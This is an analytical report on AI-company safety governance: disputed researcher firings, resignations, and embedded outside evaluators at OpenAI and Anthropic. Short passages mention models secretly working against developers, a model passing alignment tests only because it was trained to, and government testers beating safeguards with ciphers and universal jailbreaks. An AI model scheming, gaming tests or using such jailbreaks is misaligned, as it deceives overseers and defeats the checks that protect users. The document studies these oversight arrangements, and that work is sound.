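On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

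The three denied this in an open letter a week later. They said that OpenAI's communication about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal until then, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they alleged the company's reasons were pretexts for punishing them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers, and that they worried OpenAI might go back on a recent safety commitment.

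OpenAI replied that there had been a "significant breach of trust", that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had not abandoned its commitment. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the dispute attracted extra attention because the researchers had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack.

Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), Joshua Achiam, who left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, did not think that safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but said that the kind of information they had allegedly mishandled was crucial to whether the firings were justified. Sending a stranger the design of an unreleased model is quite different from telling an evaluator about a fault it is already helping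 to study. It would also help to know whether other staff had done the same thing and kept their jobs.

Mitchell's dismissal in 2021 raised the same difficulty. In both cases the company said it was protecting confidential information, the researchers believed they were punished for speaking up, and the evidence that could settle the matter was confidential. A company in this position could ask an independent lawyer to examine the evidence and publish a conclusion that leaves out the confidential details. OpenAI would have much to gain from such a review if its account is accurate.

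Even if the researchers had shared information for the public's benefit, SB 53 would probably not have protected that disclosure, because an outside safety organisation is neither the attorney general nor a federal authority. This is a serious gap, since many of the people best able to judge a warning about AI work at such organisations.

### Two resignations

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI the same autumn and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework.

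Robinson complained about OpenAI's culture more than any particular rule. He wrote that the company's approach of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He thought the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, and wanted the kind of care taken at nuclear power plants. OpenAI said it continues to strengthen its safety measures.

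Trial and error has some merit, because laboratory tests miss many of the ways people use a chatbot, and a company can correct a wrong answer about the news fairly quickly. It is much harder to defend for a model that can break into other companies' computers, because the first failure may do the damage before the company can fix the problem. Robinson pointed to the Hugging Face breach, which supports his argument well.

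Some internet users were more sceptical and suggested that people who quit AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they own. That is a fair request, since a financial stake could bias what they say in either direction, but having a stake doesn't make the argument wrong. If only people with savings can afford to speak out, that is a reason to protect people without savings.

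Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic a month earlier. According to Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, Coxon had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote in a post that neither company was "acting responsibly". Hopkins reports that the post had 104 million views by the next day. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

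Robinson and Coxon could both make their main point without leaking a secret. Robinson reasoned partly from incidents that were already public, and Coxon gave a judgment about two employers. This kind of warning is legally safer than Haugen's, but readers have less to check and must decide how far to trust the person. With a leaked test result, they can compare it with what the company said.

### Should safety staff leave?

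On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The case for leaving depends on whether staff can reduce more risk from outside.

When safety researchers leave, a company loses skilled people and has more trouble persuading customers and lawmakers that it takes safety seriously. Those who leave can also advise governments or check companies' work without risking a promotion.

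The company will usually replace staff who resign, and if a less careful researcher takes the job, the model may become more dangerous. Staff who stay can see unreleased models, notice faults months before the public does, and sometimes get them fixed. Those who leave lose that access, and what they know quickly goes out of date. Confidentiality agreements usually still bind them, so they may be free to give opinions but not evidence.

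Earlier departures have had mixed results. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after both leaders left in 2024, leaving fewer people working on the problem, at least as a dedicated team. But Kokotajlo's refusal to sign a non-disparagement agreement helped free many former colleagues from theirs. A group who left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic, which publishes more about some risks than most of its rivals do but also competes in the race that worries Coxon.

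One resignation rarely gives a company much reason to change, but a threat by many employees to leave can. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just fired. He returned within days. Nobody has organised anything similar over a safety demand, and it would be harder, since staff disagree about the risks and many own shares that a delay could make less valuable. Still, executives would find it hard to ignore a specific demand from most of a safety team, such as longer testing before a release.

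Staff can also stay and say publicly that the danger is real, as Hubinger's reply to Coxon suggests. This is probably better than leaving quietly or staying quietly, as long as the employer tolerates it. It may not work for junior staff, or at a company that has just fired people whom colleagues saw as outspoken.

So Bengio's advice seems too general. A researcher who can point to decisions that changed because of their work has a good reason to stay, particularly if they can take objections to the board. The case for leaving is much stronger for someone whose objections change nothing, and stronger still for someone whose job is to write safety reports they no longer believe. By staying, that person would help mislead the people the reports are supposed to inform.

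## Can outsiders check what internal teams report?

Someone reading a company's safety report has to trust that the company ran the right tests and described the results fairly. An outside evaluator can check this, but needs five things to do it well:

- **Access** to the models, records and staff behind the company's claims.
- **Expertise**, to tell a good test from a poor one.
- **Independent funding**, so that a harsh verdict doesn't cost the evaluator its income.
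- **Freedom to publish**, including findings the company dislikes.
- **Someone able to act** on the result, such as a board or a regulator.

Evaluators used to see a model mainly just before its launch. OpenAI said in a survey answer to the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model. It named the American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo Research among the testers it worked with. Testers with that kind of access can learn what a model can do, but not whether the company's monitoring works or what its staff are worried about.

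METR got more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let its staff use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman each promised to host **embedded assessors**, who work inside the company and have some right to publish what they find.

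### METR inside Anthropic

Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff, with company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

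Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, points out that the company cannot veto the team's reports. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered.

METR does well on access and expertise, since assessing frontier models is its main work. It has long relied on donations instead of fees from AI companies, which helps keep it independent. It is weak on power because it can't stop a release or make Anthropic fix a fault. Its findings change something only if the board, customers, investors or lawmakers respond to them.

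### OpenAI's four pilots

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and what staff say needs confirmation |
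| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results about internal-only models stay private |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

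Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks on site from early December. OpenAI must approve each of them, and decides whether to grant any extra access they request. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It is taking no payment beyond computing costs and equipment. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce may therefore have more power than METR has at Anthropic, because OpenAI's board can reverse the executives' safety decisions.

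The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal-only OpenAI model. If Transluce found a similar fault in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

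This rule keeps office rumours out of the reports, but a worried employee may want to speak privately. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees are likely to make contact this way so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach.

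Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with limited access, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more.

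Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they break Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work. Goodfire could still make OpenAI's models safer, but an evaluator that reports mainly to the company's own researchers is not much of a check on those researchers.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and its reviews show what kinds of problems an outsider can find. In May 2026, it examined the company's argument, based partly on a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR found that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

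METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A reader who saw only that the two agreed would have learned little about how well Anthropic had reasoned.

The pattern was similar in October, when METR staff reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They attributed much less of the low risk to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't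 confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR agrees with Anthropic in this review, but reporting only that would be misleading. If a risk is low because a model lacks ability, it may not stay low with the next model.

For this review, the three reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and had not yet received employee-like access. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

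Two more METR publications followed on 5 November, both about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up, but was very uncertain about this.

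The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the models Anthropic had in July. METR agreed that the models' catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

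Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible. But it was close to a half-truth, since few readers would guess that "not yet by a factor of 2" could mean 1.97. Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed this out.

### Why Anthropic removed the evidence

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about research speed but cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the hidden material had more than one plausible interpretation. Other experts can't check METR's interpretation without seeing that material.

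Redactions caused fewer problems in earlier reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found them justified on balance, and the May 2026 report on four companies noted few that affected its conclusions. Redactions became an obstacle once the subject was the speed of AI research, where the evidence is valuable to competitors and the public has a strong interest in seeing it.

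On 27 November, a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In reply, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused to give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Anthropic has a fairly good reason for not publishing the material. If it has found techniques that double the speed of AI research, publishing them would help every rival go faster, which people worried about the speed want to avoid. This is a weaker reason not to show the evidence to a few officials in confidence. Charnock and colleagues propose dividing disclosures about internal models into public summaries and confidential details, and that split would suit this evidence too. A parliamentary committee may be too prone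 to leaks to receive trade secrets, but the UK's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the security of its models.

OpenAI can also delay its assessors' reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but a finding that the company's tests are poor doesn't need it. A fixed maximum delay would prevent slow repairs from keeping any report private for long.

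### Bank examiners and auditors

Amodei compared embedded assessors to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee. The critic Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agencies can fine the bank or order it to change.

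Bank examiners normally keep their findings secret, whereas METR's job is to tell the public. Examiners' power helps only if they use it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough.

Financial auditors are a closer match for evaluators whom the company chooses and pays. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. An auditor paid for both risks losing both fees if it objects to the accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, required lead partners to rotate off each client's audit, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

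Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several rules at once, the result doesn't show how much effect paying auditors from a central pool had by itself.

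Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture looks more like the old system in Gujarat. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will test models and safeguards from inside the company, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, though it thinks pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Accenture therefore has two commercial reasons to stay friendly with Anthropic, which deserves some credit for admitting that direct funding is a problem.

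Evaluators can lose independence even when the companies they assess don't pay them. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules for accountants.

Outside assessors who need a company's permission for access face a similar pressure to please it. Transluce hopes for a broader assessment at OpenAI in 2027, but OpenAI will decide whether it happens. A right of access that does not depend on the company's opinion of the previous report would remedy this.

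### Governments and shared standards

Government institutes have public funding and can handle secret information. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes unreleased versions of their safeguards to attack. The testers got past the safeguards in several ways, including by disguising requests with ciphers and by using "universal jailbreaks", which work across many subjects. The companies used the results to strengthen the safeguards.

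But companies still largely decide what the institutes see, and the tests have critics. In April 2026 the newsletter Transformer ran a piece headlined *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Some of the federal bills propose a legal right of access, which would make these institutes the strongest check available on at least three of the five counts: access, funding and power.

**Mandatory audits** would stop companies from declining to be checked. Illinois will require them from 2028, but large developers will pay for their own, so the state will need rules on who may do the work. It also isn't clear what standard auditors should use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well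 on an alignment test only because it was trained to pass. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself so other researchers can debate it and improve the methods.

That objection is strong against certificates that declare a model safe, but weaker against simpler audits, such as checking whether a company ran the tests it promised or, as METR did, whether it counted its survey answers correctly.

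Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, which could settle questions such as what assessors may see and how long a company may delay a report. The companies' involvement would be useful because they know the systems best, but they would also be writing the rules for their own inspections. American accountants used to set the standards for auditing listed companies, until Congress gave that job to a new public board after Enron. An AI standards body would be more credible if evaluators, governments and groups representing the public could outvote the companies.

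Evaluators have started writing standards too. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. A common format would make it easier to compare the conditions that companies give their assessors.

### Who could check for misinformation?

None of these embedded teams is responsible for measuring how often a chatbot misinforms people. Anthropic's August risk report covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests in areas including hacking, laboratory planning and whether the model would deceive its overseers. Transluce's pilot comes closest, because the tests it will review cover deception and manipulation by models. However, a chatbot could pass all of these tests and still give inaccurate answers about the news, for example in Hindi.

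Outsiders don't need special access to check some of what internal teams report. Broadcasters and fact-checkers test chatbots with their own questions, and the UK's AI Security Institute helped run experiments that set AI against champion debaters. These methods can't show what real users ask, which answers they believe, or how many people see a given error.

Researchers would probably need Anthropic's help to measure how often Claude answers questions about elections wrongly, because few conversations are about elections. If they expected about 5% of answers to be wrong and wanted to measure the rate to within one percentage point, they would need roughly 1,800 answers. According to Anthropic's usage figures, elections or voting come up in only 0.51% of Claude's American conversations, so finding 1,800 would take about 350,000 randomly chosen ones. Requests for advice on how to vote make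 up 0.01%, so finding 1,800 of those would take 18 million conversations, more than any outside group could collect from volunteers.

A proper study would need several kinds of data:

- a random sample of conversations about news, health and elections, with names removed and enough from each major language;
- the sources the chatbot used, and whether people opened them;
- a record of changes to the model and its instructions, so that researchers can see what made the answers better or worse;
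- complaints from users and the company's own test results;
- permission to run experiments with users who agree to take part.

Social media offers a partial precedent. During the 2020 American election, Meta let a group of academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram with people who had consented. In one, replacing the usual feed with a chronological one showed people more content from untrustworthy sources, but didn't measurably change their political attitudes over three months. Outsiders could hardly have learned this without Meta's cooperation. But Michael Wagner, an academic who observed the project, called it "independence by permission", because the researchers depended on Meta for the data and for knowing what to ask for.

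The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request unpublished data from the platforms and search engines it covers, but not every AI developer runs such a service.

Privacy is a better reason than trade secrecy for refusing this kind of access, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and politics. Researchers could protect users by analysing conversations on the company's premises and taking away only totals. OpenAI already has a secure on-site environment for its safety assessors, and fact-checkers could work the same way.
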